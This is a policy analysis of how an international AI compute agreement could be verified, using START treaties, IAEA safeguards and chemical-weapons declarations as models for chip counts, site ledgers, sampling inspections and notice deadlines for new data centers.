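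Private owners would need help to prepare. From the early 1990s, the Pentagon ran a program that sent experts to help defense contractors identify what a foreign inspector might learn by accident and how to protect it. Data center companies have similar worries about their network layouts and customers. START I's rules also offered some protection. For example, only the host's escorts could use cameras, and inspectors could not interfere with work at a site except as the treaty allowed. In a data center, the rule against interference would mean checking a server without stopping the training run on it.

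### How many servers to check

Suppose a site declares 100,000 H100s in 12,500 eight-chip servers. Ten inspectors work in five pairs, and each pair takes five minutes to find a server, read its label and confirm what is inside. Checking every server would take them more than eight days without a break. Checking a random sample would be much faster, and they can work out the sample size they need with a short calculation.

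Call an entry false if the server is missing or contains different chips from those declared. If 1 percent of the entries are false, one random check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that *n* checks all find nothing wrong is about 0.99<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>. To reach 95 percent:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

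The inspectors therefore need 299 checks, which they could finish in five hours. With 100 checks, their chance would fall to 63 percent.

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the site. It is about 295 for a site with exactly 12,500 servers and just under 300 for one ten times as large. It depends mainly on how small a fraction of false entries the inspectors want to detect. If only 0.1 percent of the entries are false, they need about 3,000 checks, and a sample of 300 would find none of the false entries roughly three times out of four.

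Sampling works much less well for choosing which sites to visit. Suppose five entries on a list of 500 sites are false, again 1 percent. Inspectors would need to visit 225 sites for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. On a list of 100 sites with one false entry, they would need to visit 95. Governments should therefore plan to visit nearly every large site during the baseline round and use sampling mostly inside the buildings.

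Inspectors also have to choose servers at random from the whole site. If an owner has removed 125 servers from a single hall, a random sample will probably include one of the missing servers, but a tour of two halls picked by the host probably won't. The freeze would have to cover smaller objects than it did under START I, because one van can carry several servers. Inspectors would have to hold vehicles at the gate until they had drawn and checked their sample.

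A false entry does not prove cheating, because someone may have moved a server for repair and forgotten to update the records. If 1 percent of an honest company's entries are wrong, inspectors will also find an error 95 percent of the time. They would then need to check more servers and look for a pattern, such as whether the missing chips are the newest ones or all left on the same day.

A sample from the declaration also cannot reveal servers that the owner left off it. To find those, inspectors would have to pick racks at random on the floor and look for their serial numbers in the declaration. Accountants check warehouse stock against the records in both directions for the same reason. Neither check would find servers at an undeclared site.

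### A chip registry and sales records

The serial numbers would be most useful in a registry that tracked each chip from the factory. The manufacturer would enter a chip when it left the production line, and each buyer would record where it went. Inspectors could then look up any chip they found, and a government could ask for the location of every chip sold to a particular company. The registry would be fairly simple to set up for future chips, because a handful of firms design and manufacture most of them.

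A number on a label is weak evidence by itself, because someone can copy it. On a working server, a heat sink or cooling plate may also hide the chip's label. Software can report the number instead, but the owner controls the software. A stronger check would use a secret key stored in each chip. Inspectors would send the chip a random number, and the chip would use its key to produce a reply that the registry could verify. MIRI's researchers warn that current chips could not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using another device to answer in the chip's place.

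The same key could help show where a chip is between inspections. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond shows that whatever sent it is less than 150 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Timings from several servers would narrow the location to a region, though probably not to a building. But an owner with a stolen key could place a fake chip in the declared data center and send the real one somewhere else.

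Chips that companies have already bought pose a bigger problem. Many have passed through server makers, distributors and cloud companies, and some have crossed borders illegally. A government would have to reconstruct their movements from sales records and compare the result with the declarations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar check using customs data, which would treat a region's importing far more AI chips than its declared sites need as a sign of cheating. China already makes its own chips and uses older ones, and the paper notes that a country could evade the check by doing either.

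This comparison would be too coarse to find a single hidden cluster. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world has about 35 million H100-equivalents, though the true number could easily be 20 million or 60 million. A 1 percent error would be 350,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill three 100 MW sites. Sales records could still expose a very large diversion, and inspectors could use them to decide which companies' declarations to examine first.

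Electricity records offer another rough check. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating how much computing a site does from its power consumption, but they expect this to catch only large violations. A site that declared 100,000 chips but drew only enough power for 40,000 would have to explain the difference, while a few hundred missing chips would go unnoticed.

### A six-month ledger

After the first count, each site could keep a ledger like the one below. The figures are invented, and for simplicity all the chips are H100s.

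| Entry | Chips | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---:|---|
| Opening stock, January 1 | 100,000 | The previous update and inspection |
| Arrivals | +24,000 | The seller's records and the registry |
| Failed chips removed | −2,000 | Repair records and the chips themselves |
| Departures | −12,000 | Arrivals declared at other sites |
| Closing stock, June 30 | 110,000 | A count or random sample on site |

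If inspectors count 109,400 chips on June 30, 600 are missing. That is only about half a percent of the stock, but 600 H100s working at half their peak 8-bit speed could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 20 days. MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs that reach that total. If the missing chips came from 75 whole servers, a random sample of 300 servers would have about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of the 75.

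The line for failed chips is the easiest to abuse. Every arrival should match a sale or a departure from another site, and every departure should match an arrival, but a chip reported as broken has no matching entry elsewhere. Its owner could have sold it or installed it in a hidden cluster. To prevent this, owners could keep failed chips in a locked room until inspectors have read their serial numbers. If a manufacturer takes a chip back for repair, it should record the return in the registry, and any replacement should appear as a new arrival.

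The ledger should also have separate lines for each chip model. Otherwise, an owner could replace 12,000 old chips with 12,000 much faster ones and report an unchanged total. START I listed missiles by type for a similar reason, because replacing one missile with another could add several warheads without changing the number of missiles.

### Which changes need their own notice

Missiles are few enough that their owners can report each change individually, but there are too many chips for that. The site in the ledger loses 2,000 chips to failure in six months, or about 11 a day. If every failure needed a notice, this one site would generate notices more often than the United States and Russia exchanged them for their entire nuclear forces under New START.

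Small changes could wait for the six-month update, and larger ones could follow START I's five-day rule. A sensible trigger might be 5,000 H100-equivalents, with arrivals and departures counted separately. The example site would send about 14 notices a year, and 100 such sites would send about 1,400, which is fewer than New START produced. If the trigger were 1,000, they would send 7,200. Automated systems could probably handle that many, but analysts would have more trouble finding the important ones.

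The count should accumulate from one notice to the next, because an owner could otherwise split a delivery of 20,000 chips into five truckloads and report none of them. A fixed number is better than a percentage. At a site with a million H100-equivalents, a 5 percent trigger would let the owner add or remove almost 50,000 without telling anyone until the next update. That is more than four times as many as a 10 MW site holds, and a site of that size would itself have to be on the list.

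Shipments to undeclared places, such as a warehouse, should require notice at a much lower threshold, perhaps 100 chips, because the notice of departure may be the last record of those chips. When chips move between two declared sites, either site's next update should reveal a mistake.

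## Giving notice of a new site

The six-month ledger covers only sites already on the list. Under START I, a party usually sent two notices to add a site, one at least 30 days before weapons arrived and another within five days after the site opened. New START dropped the advance notice. An AI agreement would also have to specify which event triggers the duty to report, because a data center can be visible from orbit long before its first chips arrive.

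### START I's rules

The general rule, in paragraph 9 of the first section of the US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*, required a party to give at least 30 days' notice before treaty-limited weapons appeared at a site that the database did not list for them. The notice gave the site's name, function and coordinates. The rule covered missiles, mobile launchers and heavy bombers. It also covered missile first stages and, for mobile missiles, the solid rocket motors inside those stages. Covering these parts made it harder to avoid the rule by moving a missile in pieces.

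This wording dates from a month before the treaty took effect, when the five governments replaced the 1991 text through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Notification Prior to the Change in Function of a Facility* (1994). The 1991 text counted the 30 days back from any undeclared "activity" connected with listed weapons, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*. The new version counted them back from a weapon appearing at the site, a weapon leaving it, or the opening date that the party would give in its later notice. These events are much easier to date than an "activity," which may be why the governments made the change.

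The notice period was longer for missile factories. Under paragraph 10, a party had to report a planned factory at least 90 days before the first missile or first stage left it. According to the US analysis, the other side needed this time to prepare for continuous monitoring, as at Votkinsk. Monitors had to give 30 days' notice before surveying a plant, and the host then had six months to supply the logistical support they requested. Ninety days was therefore enough for a survey and some planning, but probably not for finishing a permanent monitoring post. The negotiators based the period on what the other side had to do after receiving notice, and the same reasoning would suit data centers. If inspectors need to install cameras or power meters before a site starts up, the notice period should give them time to do so.

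Silos followed a different rule, because paragraph 11 applied to construction itself. Within five days after excavation began, a party had to report the silo's coordinates, its base, the type of missile it would hold and the date excavation began. Under the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a new silo counted toward the treaty's limits once crews had finished both the excavation and the concrete, or 12 months after excavation began, whichever came first. From then on, it counted as holding a missile, like any other silo. Without the 12-month limit, a party could have kept a nearly finished silo out of the totals by delaying the last pour of concrete.

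Other new weapons began to count when they came out into the open, where satellites had at least some chance of seeing them. A mobile launcher counted when it first left the factory, a submarine's launch tubes when the submarine was launched, and a bomber when workers first rolled its airframe out of the assembly building.

### From the first notice to the first inspection

If a party planned to open a new missile depot on June 30, it had to send the advance notice by May 31. After opening the depot, it had until July 5 to send the second notice, which gave the number and type of missiles there. The site diagram followed through diplomatic channels within 48 hours. If the second notice went out on July 5, the treaty gave the other side 60 days, until September 3, to carry out a new facility inspection.

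The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* describes these visits as essentially baseline inspections for sites added later. The visits did not count against the 28 routine inspections each side had per year, so a party could not exhaust the other side's quota by opening many sites.

START I also barred a new mobile-missile base from holding what the treaty called an exercise dispersal until inspectors had visited or the 60 days had run out. In these exercises, missile units practiced leaving their base and scattering across the countryside. The rule gave the owner a reason to welcome an early visit, and the time limit kept the other side from delaying the exercise indefinitely by staying away.

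A similar rule for compute might let an owner install and test chips immediately but delay its largest training runs until the inspection. This would cost much less than leaving the whole site idle, since the chips could serve customers in the meantime. It would also be much harder to check, because a satellite has a fair chance of seeing dozens of launchers leave a base but cannot see whether a data center is training a model or answering questions.

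### New START's five-day rule

Under New START, a party reported a new facility within five days after it emerged, using the same kind of notice it used for other database changes. The treaty had no 30-day warning, no 90-day notice for factories and no special inspection for new sites, so inspectors had to use an ordinary visit to see one.

New START also loosened the rule for silos. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a party still had to report the construction of a new silo within five days, but the silo did not count until crews had installed its door and closed it for the first time. There was no 12-month limit. In principle, a party could dig dozens of silos and leave off the doors to stay under the launcher limit, though the other side would know where they were.

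Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev told their negotiators in July 2009 to make verification simpler and cheaper than it was under START I. That instruction explains the general direction of the changes, but not this one. Perhaps advance notice seemed less important because both forces were shrinking and the two sides knew each other's bases well. The 48-hour notices from missile factories also gave some warning of new missiles headed to a new base, though not of missiles moved there from an existing base.

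Critics thought the system had become too weak. A working group set up by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained in *New START* (2010) that the treaty "substantially reduced" data exchanges and notifications. The group was most worried about mobile missiles, because New START had dropped the limits on the size of their bases. Its best evidence came from the State Department's 2005 compliance report. Russia had moved some new mobile launchers to an undeclared "break-in" area more than 60 miles from their factory without reporting that they had left. It had also kept other launchers outside their declared areas for long periods, and eventually agreed to inspections where it kept them.

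These were serious violations, but they happened while START I's 30-day rule was in force. The group pointed out that no cheater would send accurate notices of something it meant to hide. A longer notice period does little to prevent such cheating, but it is more useful for avoiding false alarms, because the other side learns what a new site is for before its analysts have to guess.

Defenders of New START replied that inspectors would visit each site more often. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted Admiral Mullen as saying there would be "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year." That figure counts each Type One visit twice. Frequent visits are a reasonable substitute for advance notice when a site changes slowly, because inspectors who arrive three months later will probably find the same missiles.

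The five-day rule is much riskier for AI chips than for missiles. A missile does not become more powerful during five days at an unlisted base, but a 10 MW data center could pass the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about a day. Its owner could exceed the limit four times before notice was due. A strict agreement would therefore need advance notice, at least of the first chips.

### Why most construction needed no notice

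Because START I's general rule depended on the arrival of weapons, a party could clear land, lay roads and build bunkers for years without reporting any of it. This made sense for missile depots, because an empty bunker is harmless, satellites could watch the work, and neither military wanted to explain every building it put up. The rule also spared the parties from arguing about what an unfinished building was for. The purpose of an unfinished silo was easier to judge, because a deep concrete shaft at a missile base has few other uses.

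A data center is like a bunker in that the building can hold many things, and its owner may not have decided what to put there. It is also like a silo in that it takes far longer to build than to fill. If the duty to report began only 30 days before the chips arrived, a rival government would have little time to raise a concern or plan an inspection. But if it began with construction, companies would also have to report buildings that never hold an AI chip.

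### What nuclear inspectors changed, and the dispute with Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced the same choice with nuclear plants. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Code 3.1, one of the technical rules under each country's safeguards agreement, specifies when the country must send the agency design information for a new plant. The 1976 version normally required this no later than 180 days before the plant first received nuclear material. As under START I's paragraph 9, the deadline depended on the arrival of the controlled item, so a country could lawfully finish most of a plant before telling the agency.

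The IAEA's Board of Governors changed the rule in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much of its nuclear program Iraq had hidden. Under modified Code 3.1, a country sends preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorizes construction, whichever comes first. It sends fuller information at least 180 days before construction starts, and again at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Besides helping with detection, the earlier notice lets inspectors ask for cameras and measuring points while they are still cheap to add. It would do the same for inspectors who wanted to monitor a data center's power lines and network cables.

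Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, after the public had learned that it was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the change, which its parliament had not ratified, and going back to the 1976 version. The agency replied in its May 2007 report that Iran could not change the rules on its own, and that Iran's safeguards agreement had no procedure for suspending them.

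The disagreement soon mattered, because on September 21, 2009, Iran told the agency that it was building another enrichment plant, at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Inspectors visited in October and found construction well advanced but no centrifuges yet. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007 and expected to start it in 2011. Its notice was therefore at least nine months early under the 1976 rule but about two years late under the modified rule.

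Even the date of the decision was in doubt. The IAEA's November 2009 report described satellite images that showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. The images could not show when Iran made the decision, so the agency had to ask Iran for documents and compare its account with the images. Iran applied the modified code again from January 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers and stopped in February 2021. The agency has continued to treat the code as binding.

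For a company, the nearest equivalent to this trigger is the board's vote to fund a data center. A listed company might announce the vote, but a government building a secret site would not, and it could later give whatever date suited it. An AI agreement could still require notice when the decision is made, as long as it also set a deadline that outsiders can check, such as the start of excavation. Both requirements should be in the main text, so that no party can argue, as Iran did, that it had never ratified a technical rule.

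### Possible triggers for a compute site

The table compares seven later or more visible events that could start the duty to notify. The warning is the time between the event and the site's first large training run.

| Trigger event | What outsiders can see | How an owner could mislead them | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Property records, where they are public | Buy through a shell company | Longest, but many plots never become data centers |
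| Permit | Building plans and generator counts, where they are public | Describe the site as a warehouse, or classify the plans | Long |
| Grid agreement | Utility records, if the utility cooperates | Split the load between several customers, or generate power on site | Long |
| Ground-breaking | Cleared land and foundations | Use an existing building, or dig underground | Fairly long |
| Energizing | A substation, cooling equipment and a steady electrical load | Claim the load is for other computing | Short |
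| First chip delivery | Sales and registry records, but very little from above | Use smuggled or unregistered chips | Very short |
| First large training run | Nothing reliable from outside | Call it inference, or divide it into smaller runs | None, unless the owner reports it in advance |

The paperwork triggers give the most warning but would produce many useless notices, because developers often look at several plots and ask several utilities for power before they choose a site. Public records also differ greatly between countries, so a rule based on permits would be easy to check in much of the United States and much harder in China. That would put Washington at a disadvantage. A site with its own gas turbines might never need a grid agreement, so a trigger based on those agreements could miss it.

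Ground-breaking is easier to check from outside, but a satellite photograph of a foundation does not show what the building will become. Data centers are usually recognizable by their cooling equipment, which builders install much later. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that this equipment stands out because a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. An analyst who noticed such a building that was not on any list could use older satellite images to find out roughly when the digging began, even if nobody recognized the site at the time. The owner would then have trouble claiming that construction had only just started.

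Some sites have no ground-breaking because they use existing buildings. The first Colossus data center in Memphis, for example, occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory. The earliest outward signs of such a site would be new substations and cooling equipment.

Electricity use is good evidence that a building contains a lot of computing, because data centers draw a high and nearly constant load. But cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. An owner could claim that an AI site was a mine until someone looked inside. Energizing is also hard to define at a campus that connects its buildings one at a time, so a rule would have to set a threshold in megawatts.

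Chip delivery is the closest match to START I's general rule, and it avoids arguments about what a building is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that inspectors at a data center would be looking for chips anyway. But chip deliveries are harder to see than missile deliveries, because chips arrive in ordinary boxes and a missile is about as long as a truck. Outsiders would have to depend on sales records, which often show who owns the chips but not where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, but even tracing every chip to its owner would not show that the owner had opened a new site.

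A notice triggered by training would come too late for a list of sites, because the building, power and chips would already be in place, but it could still be useful as an additional notice. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require governments to report training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations before they start, with the training code and an estimate of the total computation. If the treaty's agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked, which makes this much closer to a license than anything START I required for a new base.

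### Combining construction and chip notices

Two notices would probably work best, as under START I, but with the first one much earlier. An owner would report a new site within five days after ground-breaking, as with a silo, and give notice again at least 30 days before the first AI chips arrived. For an existing building, the start of work on a large new power supply or cooling system could replace ground-breaking. Whether five and 30 days are right depends on how fast companies build and fit out these sites.

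The construction notice should depend on what the building can support, because its owner may not know who will rent it. A sensible test might be whether the plans provide at least 10 MW for computing equipment and enough cooling for dense racks of AI chips. The notice would give the location, the planned power and the expected date of the first chips. Some of these buildings would hold ordinary servers instead, and their owners could report this without waiting for an inspection. If an owner later replaced those servers with AI chips, that change of use would require its own notice.

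START I had a separate category of notices for correcting earlier ones, including when a party rescheduled an activity. Data centers would need such notices far more than missile bases did, because plans for them will change often. An owner who reported a planned 200 MW site and built only 50 MW should be able to correct the entry without raising suspicion, provided the owner corrects it before the chips arrive.

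The silo rule's 12-month limit might also be worth copying in an agreement that capped total computing power. After a fixed time, a site would count as full of chips even if its owner still described it as under construction. At the average of 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a 200 MW site would count as 220,000 H100-equivalents. An owner who thought this was too high could invite inspectors to count the chips.

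None of this would force a determined cheater to report a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners actively concealed them. But two triggers would give the other side two separate ways to find such a site. An owner that reported neither event would have to hide a large building from satellites and explain why thousands of chips were missing from the sales records.

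## Fitting the notice period to the speed of commercial construction

Two notices, one within five days after ground-breaking and one 30 days before the first chips arrive, would give a rival government plenty of warning of a site that takes two years to build, but much less of one that takes four months. Companies have built large AI sites at both speeds, and once a hall has power, they can fill it with chips in about three weeks.

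### How long the sites take

The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), which draws on the same research, gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years. In early 2026, the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, the AI developer that built the Colossus sites in Memphis. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, cites a benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW site on undeveloped land.

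Epoch AI also keeps a dated history of each site. The table uses Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), *Colossus 2* (2026), *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It gives chips in H100-equivalents and counts days from the start of work.

| Site | Work began | First chips running | A later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | April 24, 2024 | 25,000 after 109 days | 200,000 after 299 days |
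| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 28, 2025 | 278,000 after 233 days | 1,112,000 after 472 days |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 31, 2024 | 127,000 after 483 days | 1,019,000 after 884 days |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | October 8, 2023 | 19,000 after 612 days | 81,000 after 1,045 days |

Abilene is the most typical of the four. It has eight similar buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power. The first took 16 months, close to the 15 months that Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives for comparable projects. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks in June 2025, and the building was fully running about three months later. The last two buildings probably opened around November 1, 2026.

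Horinger was slower, and some of its buildings stood unfinished for a long time. Building 4, for example, was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but did not start running until May 2026. A shortage of chips could explain the delay, but so could late cooling equipment, since a crane was still over the building that March. Huawei's project began with an official ceremony, so it is weak evidence of how fast China could build a site it wanted to hide.

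All these dates are estimates. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if images show no cooling or power equipment. Its judgment that buildings at Horinger were running rests partly on colored blurs over the cooling fans, which suggest that the blades were turning. These dates could easily be wrong by a month, which is as long as START I's notice period. They could be used to catch an owner who never reported a site, but not one who sent a 30-day notice ten days late.

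### What the 122 days cover

On September 2, 2024, Elon Musk announced that xAI had brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s online in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024), which puts the start at about May 3. Epoch AI dates the first work on the Memphis site, a new road, to April 24. Fortune wrote that xAI had selected the site only in June, but that is probably when the project became public.

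NVIDIA (2024) applies the 122 days to both the supercomputer and the facility that supports it, and xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says that others had told the company to expect 24 months. But xAI used the shell of the old Electrolux factory, so it did not have to put up a building. The 122 days also exclude the search for a site and everything xAI added after the first 100,000 chips.

The company's other counts are harder to interpret. xAI says it doubled the cluster in 92 days. Added to the first 122, that makes 214 days, but the same page gives 276 days from ground-breaking to the full 200,000 chips, so the 92 days presumably began some time after the first 122 ended. SpaceX says the first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days, while Bisnow gives six months for roughly the same amount of power, and Epoch AI finds 233 days between land clearing and operation. If Epoch AI's completion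 date is right, SpaceX started counting around July 20, almost five months after the land clearing.

All three figures may be correct, because "start" can mean several things. A notification rule can't let the owner choose which meaning applies, because the owner could then shorten the other side's warning by almost five months without lying.

### Power is slow and chips are fast

xAI filled Colossus 1 much faster than it connected the site to the grid. Epoch AI found the second substation still not quite connected in March 2025, six months after the first cluster came online. The third did not look fully connected until February 2026. At Colossus 2, the company installed batteries and put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

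Abilene had a head start because a 200 MW substation, enough for the first two buildings, had stood there since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the campus's main substation, rated at 1 GW, did not look complete until July 2026, 26 months after land clearing began. The site also needed its own gas plant, which looked complete in March 2026.

Companies that build quickly tend to start with one of the slow steps already done. xAI had a factory, Abilene had a substation, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that a planned site in Lordstown, Ohio, is at a Foxconn plant with a substation already connected. Such sites give the least warning, and a notice rule would not cover some of them unless it treated new power or cooling work as the start of a project.

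Installing the chips is quick because companies have standardized it. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes the rack, with its servers and liquid cooling, as the basic unit of xAI's design. Workers can repeat the same installation because each room doesn't need its own design. NVIDIA says training at Colossus began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. Epoch AI allows about three months to install the chips in a building at Abilene or Horinger, which is still much less time than construction takes.

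Running capacity can also fall and recover without any chips leaving the site. At Colossus 1, Epoch AI's estimate fell from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000 in September 2025, while workers were replacing chillers with cooling towers, and returned to 276,000 in November. A rule that counted running chips would have required at least two notices about this maintenance, but a rule that counted installed chips would not.

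### START's deadlines on a 122-day build

The table below applies the START deadlines to Colossus 1, using the company's 122-day count. It assumes that training began on day 122, which puts the first rack on day 103. The first rack may have arrived about three weeks earlier, since Epoch AI thinks 25,000 chips were running by day 100. In that case, the deadlines based on the first rack would move earlier by the same amount.

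| Deadline | Day | State of the site |
|---|---:|---|
| Construction notice, five days after work begins | 5 | Factory shell |
| End of a 60-day inspection window after that notice | 65 | Power and cooling work |
| START I notice, 30 days before the first rack | 73 | Power and cooling work |
| New START notice, five days after the first rack | 108 | Racks arriving |
| End of START I's 60-day window after an opening notice on day 108 | 168 | 100,000 chips running for 46 days |
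| Data update for December 31, 2024 | 272 | Close to 200,000 chips |

A 30-day notice followed by a 60-day inspection window takes 90 days. That fits inside the build if the notice period starts by day 32, and a construction notice on day 5 leaves almost four weeks to spare. The other side could use an early visit to check the power supply and install meters or cameras, but it could not count chips because none would be there yet.

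START I's inspection window opened later, after the notice that a site had begun operating, and here it would have closed on day 168. In 46 days, 100,000 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed can perform about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 400 times the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban a training run. The delay would matter less under an agreement under which governments only had to disclose where their chips are.

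The inspection itself does not require 60 days. Under START I, hosts had nine hours to get a team to a site after the inspectors named it. For the largest AI sites, a window of two weeks after the first rack arrives looks practical, and inspectors could still return when the hall is full.

The six-month update can come about seven months after a change, so it is far too slow to be the only notice of a new site. A company that started work on July 1 and moved as fast as xAI did would finish on October 31 and could run its chips for three months before the next update was due on January 30.

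Colossus 1 would not have appeared in the update for June 30, 2024, because it had no chips yet. The next update was due on day 272, and by xAI's count, the site reached 200,000 chips on day 276. It would have grown from no chips to nearly its full size between two updates.

### A hall filled in three weeks

If the building and its power supply are ready and the owner only has to bring in the chips, a 30-day notice period can be longer than the whole job. Epoch AI's dates for Colossus 1 show 75,000 chips coming into operation between August 11 and September 2, an average of 3,400 a day for 22 days. A 30-day notice could still work, because an owner usually knows a delivery date more than a month ahead, but the owner would have to send it before the first truck arrived.

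Under New START's five-day rule, an owner could install about 17,000 chips before anyone else heard about them. Requiring a notice within five days of every 5,000 H100-equivalents installed would produce 15 notices in about three weeks, but they would always lag behind installation. At this speed, the owner could have 17,000 installed chips whose notices were not yet due, plus almost 5,000 more that had not yet triggered a notice. The total of 22,000 is twice what a 10 MW site holds.

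A five-day delay can leave more chips unreported at a larger site. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose by 556,000 H100-equivalents in the 70 days before June 15, 2026, or about 8,000 a day. If the chips arrived at that pace, the same rule would leave as many as 45,000 H100-equivalents unreported, though the actual deliveries were probably more spread out.

### A campus that opens in stages

Abilene raises a different problem, because outsiders had more than a year's warning of the campus, which then kept growing. The next table applies four possible rules to its eight buildings, using Epoch AI's opening dates. The figure for the third rule assumes that Oracle filled two buildings at a time over three months.

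| Rule | Messages | Most H100-equivalents running but unreported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six-month updates only | 3 | 510,000 |
| Notice within five days after each building opens | 8 | 255,000 |
| Notice after every 5,000 H100-equivalents | About 200 | About 20,000 |
| Notice 30 days before each building's first rack | 8 | None, if the planned number is right |

Under the first rule, the gap between the reported and actual number of chips would be largest from November 1, 2026, when the last two buildings probably opened, until January 30, 2027. During that time, the latest figures would still describe the campus as it was on June 30, when it had half as many chips. The second rule would close the gap within five days, but each missed or late message could leave a whole building out of the figures.

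Advance notice for each building does best on both measures. An owner would report each building's planned number of chips once, then confirm the actual number when the building was full. That makes 16 messages over about a year and a half, or roughly one a month. A notice for every 5,000 chips would still make sense when an owner adds chips to a finished building.

### What chemical plants report in advance

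Governments already get this kind of advance information from private industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets companies make many chemicals that could go into making them. It groups these chemicals into schedules, and those in Schedule 2 have some legitimate commercial uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the convention's rules for plants that make, process or use Schedule 2 chemicals.

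Under paragraph 4(c), a government forecasts the next year's activity at each of these plants at least 60 days before the year begins. The forecast gives the expected amount of each chemical, its purpose and the periods when the plant will make, process or use it. If a company later plans additional activity, the government must declare it at least five days before it starts. New START's five-day period, by contrast, began after the event. The Federation of American Scientists describes similar rules for plants making more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical.

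The companies supply the figures themselves. For example, the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guides British firms through the yearly electronic form for Schedule 3 chemicals and has an annex on extra declarations. An AI company could use a similar form to declare the chips it expects to install at each site, when they will arrive and who will use them.

According to the OPCW (2025), the international body that administers the convention, 88 states declared relevant plants or activities for 2023, and 68 of them did so on time. Those declarations described the past year, so the record for forecasts may be different. Still, if 23 percent of declaring states missed a deadline, the rule would need to treat honest mistakes leniently. Late reports would also do more harm in an industry that can fill a hall in three weeks.

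The convention's inspection timetable would not work for AI. The first inspection of a newly declared plant can come up to a year after its first declared production, three times as long as xAI took to build Colossus 1. After that, inspectors can make no more than two routine visits a year. The convention's thresholds are more useful, because a plant must handle ten times as much of a chemical to face inspection as to require a declaration. Governments could similarly declare AI sites above 10 MW but routinely inspect only those above 100 MW. That would greatly reduce the number of visits, though the smaller sites would need some other check.

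Yearly forecasts would also miss the fastest projects. A forecast for 2024 would have been due on November 2, 2023, six months before work began at Colossus 1. The five-day rule would have covered the site, but notice would not have been due until day 98. Forecasts would help more with a campus like Abilene, where the owner knows about most buildings well over a year before they open.

### Rolling forecasts and campus notices

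Quarterly forecasts would suit AI better than yearly ones. Every three months, an owner could report each site's planned capacity for the end of each of the next four quarters. Construction and chip notices would still cover projects that arose between forecasts. As under START I, an owner whose plans grew would have to correct the forecast before exceeding it.

Many forecasts would be wrong, mostly because builders are optimistic. SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, found that developers had announced nearly 600 data centers for 2026, with more than 30 GW of capacity. It now expects around 200 of them, with about 10 GW. Plans also change after work begins. Epoch AI describes how OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. A forecast that included every announced project would exaggerate a country's plans about threefold and could alarm a rival needlessly. Limiting it to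 sites where work has started or where the owner has ordered chips would remove much of this error.

For a large campus, the first construction notice could list all the planned buildings, so that the owner would not have to send a new one for each foundation. The chip notices would remain separate, because otherwise an owner could declare the largest campus it might ever build and then fill it over ten years without sending another notice. This matters for sites like Horinger, which could grow to 50 buildings according to an unconfirmed report cited by Epoch AI.

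Owners will want shorter notice for expansions, which seems reasonable for small ones. If inspectors have already visited a building, ten days' notice could be enough for an extra 20,000 H100-equivalents. As with the chip notices, the limit should apply to a running total. The case for shorter notice is weaker for big expansions. The second cluster at Colossus 2 had more computing power than the whole of Colossus 1, and SpaceX took 64 days to bring it online, which left room for 30 days' notice.

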